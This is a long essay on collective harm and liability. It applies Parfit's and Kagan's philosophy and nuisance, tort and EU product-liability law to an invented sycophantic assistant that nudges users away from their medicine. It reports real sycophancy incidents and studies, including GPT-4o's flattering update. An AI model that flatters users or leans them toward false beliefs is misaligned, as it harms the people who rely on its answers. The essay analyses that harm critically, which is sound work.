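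Parfit's principle about sets of acts also leaves unclear what makes someone a member of the harmful group, a question Nefsky raises in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. If my turn of the switch changes nothing, I can say that the other 999 torturers are the group and that I'm not part of it. Parfit later gave up the principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain why the torturers act wrongly, because pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. He also thought that we can't tell who belongs to the group without first finding out whose acts added to the harm.

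The draft recommends correcting our intuitions about thinly spread effects by imagining the same total effect concentrated on a few people. For the invented assistant, that would mean roughly 52,000 answers that each talked one person out of a medicine, with everyone else unaffected. Output review would reject every one of these answers. Parfit thought that spreading a harm out doesn't make the act less wrong, though the agent may deserve less blame, since inflicting concentrated harm can take more brutality.

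### Whether a single act makes a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that we don't need a special principle about groups, because each act has a chance of making a large difference. His main example is buying a chicken. The butcher doesn't order a new bird after every sale but orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many other people are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds, so the expected harm is

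1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken,

the same as if the butcher ordered one bird per sale. The size of the crate makes no difference to the result. More generally, if *n* acts together cause a harm *B*, and any of them is equally likely to set it off, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. An act is then worth avoiding if this exceeds the good it does.

Suppose each of the invented assistant's 100 million users gets 100 leaning answers about the medicine in a year, or 10 billion answers in total. If they cause 52,000 cases, the average answer has an expected harm of 0.0000052 cases, or one case for every 192,000 answers. The answers don't all add the same amount. If conviction follows a bell curve and rises by the same small step with each answer, the first leaning answer to every user adds about 440 cases in total and the hundredth adds about 590, because by then more people are close to stopping.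 Dividing the harm equally among the answers is therefore a fair approximation here.

Someone with better information might reject the average. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Mark Budolfson's argument that a supply chain may contain buffers, such as spare stock, and that someone who knows about them can be confident that one purchase is far from any threshold. Kagan accepts a version of this. If a shopper were certain that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, one more purchase would change nothing, because the butcher would order two crates either way. Similarly, most of the assistant's users are nowhere near giving up their medicine, and one flattering answer to such a user carries practically no risk. But the provider can't rely on this, because the same lean also reaches users who are close to stopping.

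Kagan's calculation requires some act to trigger the harm, but a torture machine with very small steps may not have a trigger. Kagan argues that it must have one. If we ask the victim at each setting whether he is in pain, he answers "no" at zero and "yes" at 1,000, so his answer must change between two neighbouring settings. Kagan concludes that those two settings must feel different, so at least one turn of the switch is noticeable.

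Nefsky disputes the last step, and Spiekermann agrees with her in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (2014). The victim could consistently report that a setting feels just like the one before it and also that he is now in pain. Similarly, a painter can fade green into orange through shades so close that nobody can tell neighbouring ones apart, yet people will notice at some point that the colour is no longer green. The philosopher Mattias Gunnemyr adds that even if there is an exact threshold, the victim may not perceive the moment of crossing it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it need not do any harm. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, published later in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, suggests that in some cases there may be no fact about whether one more contribution plays any causal role.

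*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends Kagan's side by arguing that such cases are always misdescribed. Either many of the acts make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and the expected harm is much the same. An argument of Parfit's supports the idea of small differences. If no turn of the switch makes the pain worse, then the pain after each turn is no worse than after the one before, and so the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than after one, which is absurd. So either pain can get worse without anyone noticing, or we can't chain such comparisons. Neither possibility implies that an act is innocent because nobody could notice its effect.

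This dispute matters less for the invented assistant, because a user stops taking a medicine at a definite time. Some answer triggers that, even if no one can say which, so Kagan's calculation applies. The dispute matters more for a harm such as isolation. A user may see friends a little less each month without becoming isolated in any particular week. To condemn a single answer that contributed to his isolation, we would need to accept that harms can go unnoticed or find a reason that doesn't depend on the answer making a difference.

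### Reasons that do not depend on making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, claims that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to it. She often discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which a thousand people each have a pint of water and a thousand thirsty men lie out in the desert sun. If the people pour their pints into a water cart to be shared among the men, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. Nefsky thinks that adding a pint still helps, because it makes progress towards relieving the men's thirst. Adding a pint would be superfluous if the cart were already full, because the water would only overflow. Roughly, an act is not superfluous as long as the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way.

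By the same reasoning, a leaning answer could help to isolate someone while it was still unsettled whether he would become isolated. This fits how people ordinarily talk about helping. It is still hard to explain how an act can be progress towards an outcome that would be exactly as good or bad without it.

Spiekermann suggests looking at the smallest groups of acts that a victim would notice. Suppose that a victim never notices one more turn of the switch but always notices two. Each turn then belongs to pairs that the victim would notice. On this view, taking part is wrong if there is some chance that the other torturer in such a pair will act and some chance that he won't. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and can't undo it, the last one does nothing wrong by pressing his. Parfit would probably disagree, since he was inclined to think that a torturer who acted alone and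 added one unnoticeable step to a natural pain would be acting wrongly. Spiekermann only sketches this theory, but it has the plausible implication that a chatbot provider's contribution is easier to condemn while other providers could still change theirs.

An alternative is to blame people for complicity. Nefsky examines an account by the philosopher Christopher Kutz, on which everyone who intends to do their part in a shared project is accountable for what the project causes. If we go on a picnic and you spread the blanket over a flower bed while I fetch the drinks, I may owe the gardener an apology too. This account suits a company's employees, who intend to contribute to one product, but not motorists or competing companies, who have no shared project. Nefsky also points out that I did nothing wrong at the picnic, so complicity can explain why I owe the gardener something without showing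 that I should have acted differently.

Kahn starts from the victims and asks which duties would protect them. She argues that people whose acts combine to cause serious harm should work towards an institution that can prevent it reliably, fairly and efficiently, which she calls a duty of collectivization. If serious harm is likely before such an institution exists, they also have a duty of restraint, which is to avoid adding to the harm when holding back could help prevent it. Kahn bases the duty of restraint on Nefsky's idea of helping rather than on Parfit's principles, partly because many people will ignore their duties and the victims will still need protection.

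### Judging the policy instead of the answer

These accounts were mainly designed for crowds of separate people, but the invented assistant has one provider. The provider resembles a torturer from the Bad Old Days who turns one victim's switch a thousand times, except that it does this to 100 million people. Such a torturer can't excuse himself by saying that each turn was harmless, and we can explain why without a theory of groups. Spiekermann similarly argues that although a single short drive may do no noticeable harm, we can still judge a driver's emissions over a whole year. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, observes that Parfit's puzzles can arise for one individual's course of action as well as for a group's. But an agent who controls the whole course of action could have chosen a different one.

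For a chatbot, the course of action is a policy, meaning the training, instructions and memory settings that determine what kinds of answers people get. People at the company set this policy through far fewer decisions than the 10 billion answers it produces, and those decisions determine how often the answers favor one side. If they could have released an impartial version instead, their choice made a large, measurable difference of 52,000 cases, even though no individual answer had a measurable effect.

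A provider's policy should be judged as a whole, against the other policies the provider could have adopted. A large total harm is not enough to condemn it, since almost anything that 100 million people use will harm some of them. The provider is also entitled to have the policy's benefits counted. Friendlier answers might keep an anxious person talking long enough to hear that she should see a doctor, and an impartial assistant might annoy some users so much that they turn to a worse source. Because the comparison is between whole policies, a provider can't defend its policy by showing that each answer was acceptable.

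People can also disagree about what the policy was. Glover raised this problem for the question "What if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on whether "that" means telling a lie or telling a lie to prevent a murder. A provider might describe its policy as being supportive, while a critic might describe it as telling people what they want to hear. With software, we can often avoid this argument by comparing the effects of two versions that the provider could have released.

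The puzzle about separate agents can also arise inside the company. Philosophers speak of a "problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. One team may choose the training examples, another may add a signal from users' ratings, and a third may introduce memory. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, saying that several changes that each looked beneficial had together weakened a safeguard.

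Parfit held in his draft that only individuals can deserve blame, so if every member of a group is blameless, the group is too. Kahn allows that a company itself can be responsible, and treats its members' responsibility as a separate question. Their disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a company can give someone the job of testing all the changes together. If nobody has that job, the managers who failed to assign it bear some responsibility, even if every engineer worked carefully.

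### When several companies contribute

Suppose instead that ten companies offer assistants, that all 100 million people use all ten, and that each assistant raises conviction by 0.01 standard deviations. The total rise is still 0.1. If one company made its assistant impartial, about 5,900 fewer people would stop taking their medicine, so no company can say that it makes no difference. The ten differences add up to about 59,000, which is more than the 52,000 cases the companies cause together, because we measure each one with the other nine assistants still leaning. Dividing compensation among the companies therefore requires another method.

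The torturers' defence becomes more plausible as each contribution gets smaller. If 10,000 businesses contributed equally to the same total rise, each would account for about six cases. If a million did, each would account for about 0.06, and most could truthfully say they had probably harmed nobody. Kagan's expected-harm calculation would still give them a reason to stop. But many small businesses build their chatbots on a model from one large provider. If the lean comes from that model, the provider is responsible for a policy that causes all 52,000 cases.

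A large provider may also argue that if it stopped flattering people, they would move to a rival that flatters them. Glover considered a similar excuse from someone who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another person would otherwise take it. According to Pomona College, he accepted that an act that changes nothing isn't wrong because of its effects, but warned that we often overlook some of the effects. For example, support for a political party can keep falling as each loss discourages more voters. One provider's decision to stop flattering users might similarly make it easier for others to follow. The excuse also depends on nearly all the users leaving, which the company could test. If they would leave, the company has good reason to support a rule that binds its rivals too, and Kahn's duty of collectivization would require it to do so.

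Advice from separate services can also combine to cause harm that none of their makers could have predicted. For example, a dieter might get dangerously thin by following reasonable advice from three apps. Removing any one app might have prevented this, so each may have made a large difference. The makers' best defence is that they didn't know what the other apps were advising.

### What a provider can control and foresee

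Blame usually requires more than having caused a harm. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard account on which people are to blame for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. The paper applies this account to chatbots by comparing them with novels and video games, on the theory that people can become deeply involved with a fictional character they know isn't real. Its title alludes to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. After the novel was published, people reported a rise in suicides among young men.

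Goethe had full control over his words but hardly any over what readers did with them, and he couldn't change copies already sold. Makers of online games can observe how people play and change the rules. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour to detect and respond to abuse in *League of Legends*. Chatbot companies have less control over content than game makers do, because users steer the conversation. But they can monitor conversations and update the chatbot at any time, as Replika's maker did when its companions sexually harassed users.

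| | Novel | Online game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the content | The author | The developer, with some choices by players | The user and the chatbot, within the company's limits |
| What the maker can change after release | Nothing, except in a new edition | Rules and features | The chatbot's behaviour, at any time |
| What the maker can observe | Very little | Patterns among players | Individual conversations and overall patterns |
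| Where people naturally stop | At the end of a chapter or the book | Often at the end of a level or mission | Nowhere in particular |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that chatbot companies have more responsibility than novelists or game makers, even though they can't predict individual replies. A company can't know which users will become attached to a companion, but it can foresee that some will, and its own design may make this more likely. A companion that says it missed the user yesterday exploits the habits of human friendship, and an interface that looks like a messaging app makes the companion easier to mistake for a person. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and argue that a company whose profits depend on it can't dismiss the consequences as user error or bad luck.

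The comparison works best for companions and role-play. Someone who asks an ordinary assistant whether a medicine is safe isn't playing make-believe, and a reminder that the character is fictional wouldn't correct a biased answer. Some of the tragedies described at the start of the paper also involved replies that were harmful by themselves. Voinea and colleagues concentrate on immediate and foreseeable harms and leave longer-term effects on how people see themselves and behave for future research. Their argument about control also applies to the invented assistant, because its provider could remove the lean at any time. Their argument about foresight needs more support, because the provider could discover the lean by monitoring conversations, but not that it had raised average conviction by a tenth of a standard deviation.

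A provider that didn't know about the effect might still be at fault for not finding out. Parfit distinguished what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe, and he thought blame depends on the second. Unreasonable beliefs are no excuse, so if a prudent company in the provider's position would have looked for a harm, a provider that didn't look can't claim the harm was unforeseeable. A rule that blamed only companies that knew about a harm would reward those that avoided measuring it.

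A company should look harder for harm when more is at stake. If the provider thinks there is only a 10% chance that its lean causes the 52,000 cases, the expected harm is still 5,200 cases. Parfit warned against ignoring small chances that affect very many people or are taken very many times. With enough reactors and components, an engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk of a component causing a catastrophe would soon face a catastrophe. The provider's cheapest precaution would be to give a small random group the impartial version and compare the results. It is reasonable to expect this of a company that reaches 100 million people, but not of a small business with a few hundred customers.

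What counts as prudent also changes as evidence accumulates. Before researchers tested sycophantic chatbots on people, a provider might reasonably have considered flattery a matter of style. Trials have since found that it can make people less willing to apologize and more inclined to ask an AI for advice, so a provider now has reason to suspect that it affects other attitudes too. The trials don't prove that flattery makes anyone stop taking a medicine, but they are a good reason to check whether it does.

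Voinea and colleagues recommend reminders that the chatbot is artificial, tools that show users how much they use it, limits for minors, outside audits and continued monitoring. If serious harms keep recurring despite these measures, they think a company may have to restrict the chatbot or withdraw it. The invented provider could more easily switch everyone to the impartial version. It would need to seriously consider withdrawal only if it couldn't remove the lean and the lean's harm outweighed the assistant's benefits.

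### What the user chooses and accepts

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a person who harms himself in steps too small to notice. This "self-torturer" wears a device with a thousand settings above zero. Each week he may move it up one setting for $10,000, but he can never move it down. Since he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, taking the money always seems sensible. He ends up in agony and would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

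A user who enjoys one more agreeable answer each evening is in a similar position. Each answer seems to do him no harm and is more pleasant than an argument. Spiekermann describes a remedy that Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore suggested for the self-torturer, which is to compare settings that are far apart instead of only neighbouring ones. A chatbot user could similarly reread conversations from a year ago and ask whether he would have wanted to change as he has.

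But the self-torturer knows much more than the user does. He can read the setting on the device and find out in advance what the highest one feels like. Someone who talks to the invented assistant may not know that it leans, in which case he hasn't made an informed choice to risk giving up his medicine by continuing. The self-torturer also regrets the outcome, whereas a user who has come to believe something false may be pleased with it. In Anthropic's study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that he would have agreed to the whole process.

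However, a user who knows about sycophancy and tells the assistant to stop disagreeing with him has chosen much of what follows, and a provider that overrode all such choices would be treating adults as children. His choice excuses the provider less if he is a teenager or in a mental health crisis, or if the company's design has made it hard for him to stop. It does not excuse the provider for harm to other people, such as a daughter who has to look after him when he becomes ill.

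Even when a user is partly to blame, the provider may be no less to blame. Parfit observed that there is no fixed quantity of blame to share out. Two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve half the blame that one murderer would. Similarly, a provider may be just as negligent when a user carelessly trusts its assistant as when the user is careful.

### When nobody is to blame

Kahn describes two gaps in responsibility. There may be nobody answerable for the whole of a harm that has already happened, and there may be nobody with a duty to prevent the next one. Both gaps can exist when many small contributors behave reasonably, and the dieter's three apps may be an example. Kahn regards the second gap as a serious defect in a moral theory because it leaves people exposed to harms that others could foresee and avoid. Her duties of restraint and collectivization are meant to close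 it.

A single provider could be blameless too. Suppose that before release it ran a year-long trial with an 80% chance of detecting the lean's effect on conviction, and the trial missed it. If the provider had acted carefully and had no other warning, it would be hard to blame it for the people who then stopped taking their medicine. Once better evidence appeared, the provider would have a duty to remove the lean, since it would know about the harm and be able to stop it. It might also owe something to the people it had already harmed, just as Kutz's picnicker owes the gardener an apology for flowers that someone else crushed.

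## Legal doctrines that treat many small acts as one wrong

The invented provider is easier to blame than to sue, because a claimant has to fit the complaint into a wrong that the law recognizes and usually has to prove that the wrong caused them an injury. For at least 150 years, judges have dealt with harms made up of acts too small to matter separately. Depending on the case, they have added together the acts of many people, the repeated acts of one organization, several causes of one disease, or the sales of a whole industry.

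### Many contributors to one nuisance

A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with someone's use of land or with a right that the public shares. *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873) concerned a passage that several people kept blocking. Lord Justice James observed that one wheelbarrow left there might not inconvenience anyone, but a hundred could, and that none of the hundred owners could defend himself by saying that his own did no damage. In *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival caterers ran merry-go-rounds with organs that played for most of the day. The judge granted injunctions against both. He held that when two people each know what the other is doing and their acts add up to a wrong, the victim has a remedy against either.

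Under the condition about knowledge, a chatbot provider that knows its rivals also flatter their users would struggle to argue that its own flattery is harmless in isolation. The rule would probably not cover the makers of the dieter's three apps, because they knew nothing of one another's advice.

Many of the later cases involved polluted rivers. In *Blair v Deakin* (1887), the owners of a dye works argued that their waste was harmless by the time it reached the factories downstream. The judge thought it would be "a most unjust law" if every polluter could escape because none of them fouled the water enough alone. The Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024) reviewed these river cases when it allowed a climate claim to go to trial, brought by a man with interests in coastal land against seven large emitters and fuel suppliers. A lower court had rejected the claim partly because it thought the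 polluters in such cases were always few, known and all before the court. The Supreme Court found several cases where this was not true.

In that ruling, the Supreme Court of New Zealand decided only that the climate claim was arguable. It also said that a defendant's interference must be substantial and unreasonable, which would exclude ordinary people heating their homes. The claimant wanted an injunction and a declaration, and the judges suggested that a claim for money might require closer proof of what each defendant had caused.

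In the Court of Session's *Flemings v. Gemmill and Others* (1907), Scottish farmers sued six neighbours after their cattle drank from a stream full of sewage. The court held that anyone who contributed materially to the pollution could be liable for all the damage. The farmers could also prove damage to the herd's general health without identifying a disease. Landlords could be responsible for what their tenants poured away, because pollution was the natural result of how the landlords' houses and drains were built. An AI provider that blames its users for steering their conversations is in much the same position as the landlords. American courts have sometimes been stricter about when joint liability applies. In an older opinion in the legal database CounselStack, the court rejected it for people who act independently and injure someone only indirectly.

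Nuisance law rejects the defence that one contribution made no difference, but it protects land and public rights, and nobody owns a right to impartial answers. The town with the measles outbreak has a better claim than the users who stopped taking a medicine, because public nuisance has traditionally protected public health. Even the town's claim might fail in some places. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance to the marketing of opioids.

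### One wrong made of repeated acts

The law on harassment combines acts by one organization against one person, which is closer to a chatbot user's situation. The leading American case is *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the railway Amtrak, complained of racist treatment going back to 1990. He had to file within 300 days of an unlawful practice, but much of the treatment was older than that.

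The Supreme Court distinguished hostile work environments from single events, such as a dismissal or a refused promotion, which happen on a particular day and start the time limit for a claim. A hostile work environment develops over days or years, and one insult may not be enough to sue over, so the Court treated all the acts that make up the environment as one unlawful practice. If any of them falls within the time limit, a court can consider the rest. For example, acts on days 1 to 100 and a related act on day 401 can belong to the same claim, unless the employer did something in between that ended the first environment.

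Four of the nine justices disagreed about the deadline. Justice O'Connor accepted that the harm was cumulative but would have treated each day in the hostile environment as a separate occurrence, so employees would have lost their claims for the older days. She worried that an employee could wait ten years to sue, and that by then witnesses would have disappeared and memories faded.

The majority's approach would help a user who noticed the harm only after a year of conversations. A provider that had retrained its model midway through the year might reply that the earlier answers belonged to a different series, and the user might answer that the chatbot's memory had carried the same slant into the new version. But *Morgan* helps only if the answers taken together are a legal wrong. Courts assess a hostile environment by how frequent, severe, threatening or humiliating the conduct was, and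 a year of agreeable conversation is frequent but not severe, threatening or humiliating.

Britain's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 similarly requires a "course of conduct", which means at least two occasions when the victim is one person. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company had sent a former customer repeated bills and threats over money she did not owe. One of its defences was that a computer had produced the letters. The Court of Appeal rejected this because people program computers, and it let the claim proceed. An AI provider would probably do no better by arguing that nobody at the company wrote its chatbot's replies. However, the Act covers only oppressive conduct, and each of the letters was objectionable on its own, unlike a harmless AI answer.

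### Several causes of one illness

A defendant in an injury case often argues that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway. Courts normally ask whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's wrong, and they have relaxed this test in several situations.

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a foundry worker developed a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from a pneumatic hammer, which the employer had operated lawfully, and some came from grinders, which it had not. The House of Lords allowed the worker's claim because the dust from the grinders had made a material contribution to the disease, meaning one that was more than negligible.

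If convictions build up as dust does, this rule could greatly increase the invented provider's liability. A lean that shifts everyone's conviction by 0.1 standard deviations contributes to the conviction of all 187,000 users who stop taking their medicine, including the 135,000 who would have stopped without it. But if a user ends up 3.05 standard deviations above the original average, the lean accounts for only 0.1 of that, and a court might well consider this contribution negligible. English courts are also still debating how far *Bonnington* applies beyond diseases that get worse with each dose.

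*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) went further. Several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos was responsible, so the workers would have lost against every employer under the ordinary test. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. In *Barker v Corus* (2006) it limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, but within months Parliament made each employer liable for all the damage in mesothelioma cases. The judges in *Fairchild* meant the exception to be narrow. By analogy, the exception might help someone who got a false belief from ten similar assistants, but it is unlikely to help someone who got it from an assistant, a newspaper and a relative.

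American law has a rule for causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm, such as two fires that merge before burning down a house. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, counts both as causes. It also counts each of three people as a cause if they push a car off a cliff by leaning on it together, when any two of them would have been enough. A provider could not deny causation by showing that a second flattering assistant, which the user consulted just as often, would have persuaded him on its own. The provider could still argue that its contribution to the combination was trivial, which the *Restatement* accepts as a defence.

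Because the provider is responsible for all of its answers, a claimant needs these rules only to separate the provider's influence from other influences, not to separate one answer from another.

### When nobody knows which company did it

Between the 1940s and 1971, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later, when they often could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed these daughters to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company had to pay a part of the damages proportional to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

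Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes using this rule for AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their systems use similar methods, and some harms will appear only after years. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES, mainly because other products are not interchangeable as the pills were.

Chatbots are not interchangeable either. A profile of the user swayed some of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested far more easily than others. It would be unfair to make the company with the steadier model pay more because it had more customers. Most users also know which assistant they used, and the provider has the records. The rule makes more sense for models that anyone can download and run without leaving a record. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a victim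 may be unable to show which of these models a criminal used, and that this gives developers a perverse incentive to make their models downloadable.

### Adding up effects before a project begins

Environmental law can require officials to add small effects together before anyone suffers harm. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Under those regulations, minor effects could be significant in combination.

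The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those government-wide regulations in 2025, which left agencies to rely on the statute and their own procedures. The same year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency approving a railway line did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage elsewhere. EU law still requires developers of large projects to describe how the effects combine with those of existing and approved projects.

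These laws don't apply to what a chatbot tells people, but a provider could use the same method before adding memory to an assistant, by testing memory together with the current training and personalization instead of testing each alone. Such a test might have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

### Judging the design instead of the answer

A claimant can avoid much of the difficulty about small acts by challenging the product's design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American law came to distinguish three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, such as a bottle that explodes because of a crack. It has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when made exactly as planned. It may also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger that isn't obvious.

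Some courts ask whether a product's design makes it more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most now weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some also require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. For the invented assistant, the alternative is the impartial version. The claimant would compare how many people stop taking their medicine under each version, then ask whether users gain enough from the lean to justify 52,000 extra cases. The provider could not win by showing that every answer passed review, just as a carmaker could not defend a badly placed fuel tank by showing that each bolt met its specification.

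The claimant also doesn't need to explain what happened inside the model. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that people have exaggerated the "black box" problem, because the design-defect standard depends on outcomes rather than how the AI reached a decision. They would apply negligence, product liability or special legislation depending on the setting.

Whether software counts as a product is unsettled, though some American courts have begun to treat apps and chatbots as products. Sharkey thinks courts should do so because AI can cause harm on such a large scale, and would also hold the developer of an underlying model responsible if it supplied a defective component. That would help if thousands of small businesses built their chatbots on one leaning model. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for product liability is weaker than many scholars suppose and prefers negligence,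 which also covers models that a company uses only internally. For a consumer assistant, the two approaches may lead to much the same argument, because a court in a negligence case would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have released the leaning version when it could have released one that didn't lean.

Neither approach makes every cumulative harm a legal injury. If a user stops taking heart medicine and has a stroke, the stroke is a legal injury, but a false belief about the medicine is not. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to some emotional and economic injuries when an AI's behavior resembles seriously wrongful human conduct. A slight tendency to agree falls far short of that, so tort law would still not cover most belief drift and loneliness.

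Sharkey and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether liability would reveal the evidence. Sharkey expects it to, because lawsuits over medicines have uncovered unknown dangers and encouraged manufacturers to keep testing. Ramakrishnan expects companies to avoid testing for risks if the results could help someone sue them. This concern is especially serious for the invented provider, because the study that would detect the lean's effect would also be the claimants' best evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over a study only if the company has done one. Courts could weaken the incentive to avoid testing by treating the failure to run an inexpensive and obvious test as carelessness. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to make sure companies investigate the risks before any harm occurs.

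### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a later update that substantially modifies one may bring it under the new rules.

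The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider factors such as how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and the needs of the people it is meant for. Compensable damage includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, which could cover an illness caused by dependence but not ordinary loneliness or a mistaken belief.

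The Directive also says that information is not a product, and a provider might argue that a chatbot's answers are only information. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the writer meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user's best reply is that the complaint is about the software that determines which answers people get, so no piece of advice has to be wrong for the complaint to hold.

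Several rules ease the claimant's burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume that a defect caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

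A stroke after someone stops taking a medicine may well be the kind of harm typically caused by a chatbot that encourages false beliefs about the medicine. The hypothetical provider could respond with its own statistics, which suggest that most people who stopped would have done so anyway. It could also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, a defence that most EU countries allow. The defence depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the company knew, so a provider that could have compared two versions of its assistant would have trouble using it.

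### Whether the lean harmed this particular user

A trial can establish general causation, but an individual claimant usually also has to prove specific causation, meaning that the lean caused their own harm. In most American and English civil cases, the claimant must show that this is more than 50% likely.

Lawyers often begin with the relative risk, the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If everyone's conviction shifts slightly, 0.187% of users stop taking the medicine instead of 0.135%, so the relative risk is about 1.4. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

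attributable fraction = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.38 / 1.38 ≈ 28%.

If we know nothing else about a user who stopped, there is about a 28% chance that the lean was the reason. That is below 50%, so all 187,000 people who stopped could sue and lose, even though the provider caused 52,000 of them to stop.

The fraction exceeds 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applied this test to families who relied on statistics to argue that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The invented assistant would fail the test only if the lean shifted everyone by about 0.22 standard deviations, a little over twice as much as it does.

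The result is very different if a typical 5% of users each shift by 2 standard deviations and nobody else changes:

| Users | Share who stop without the lean | Share who stop with the lean | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all shift slightly | 0.135% | 0.187% | 1.4 | 28% |
| Everyone, if a typical 5% shift a lot | 0.135% | 0.92% | 6.8 | 85% |
| Only the 5% who shift | 0.135% | 15.9% | 118 | 99% |
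| Only the 95% who do not | 0.135% | 0.135% | 1 | 0% |

Now each of the 922,000 people who stop could argue that the lean was probably responsible, and the provider might have to compensate all of them, including about 135,000 who would have stopped anyway. The 85% is also an average of two different groups. Someone whose messages show a rapid change of mind over the year has a much stronger case than someone who already distrusted the medicine on the first day. A long chat history may be more useful evidence than a more precise relative risk.

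The attributable fraction is only a rough guide to the probability of causation, even within a single group, because it counts extra cases but misses those that happened sooner. Suppose the lean caused half of the 135,000 people who would have stopped during the year anyway to stop several months earlier. The lean would then have affected the timing or occurrence of about 64% of all cases, but the relative risk for the year would still be 1.4. Anyone who stopped earlier and had a stroke because of the missed months of treatment would have a real complaint.

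Benefits to some users can also hide harm to others. An assistant that agrees with everyone will reassure some people who are inclined to trust their medicine. If the lean made 80,000 people stop and kept 28,000 others from stopping, the trial would still show 52,000 extra cases. But the lean would have caused about 43% of the cases that occurred, not the 28% implied by the net increase.

The relative risk is itself an estimate. In the trial with 95,000 people per group, 177 cases against 128 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.7, which corresponds to attributable fractions between 9% and 42%. Ramakrishnan explains that, in negligence, the claimant has to connect the injury to whatever made the defendant's conduct careless. The trial would therefore have to compare the leaning assistant with the impartial one, rather than with no assistant.

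Courts sometimes accept a probability of causation below 50%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld an award over a death from mesothelioma although the employer had raised the woman's risk by only 18%. But it relied on the special rule from *Fairchild*, which wouldn't ordinarily cover a chatbot. Ramakrishnan describes a more general American tendency to be lenient about causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. One influential ruling allowed a jury to infer causation where an act was negligent because it increased the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. This leniency makes most sense when good evidence is unavailable, and is harder to justify when a large trial has put the probability at 28%.

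### Proving harm to a group

The trial gives much better evidence about the users as a group than about any one of them, which is a reason to let them sue together. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. The users could prove that the lean caused about 52,000 cases without proving which ones, and the court could make the provider pay for that number. The provider would then pay for roughly the harm it had done, whereas individual lawsuits would make it pay for nothing in one version of the example and for too much in the other. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed a similar approach for toxic chemicals, where victims face the same problem of proof.

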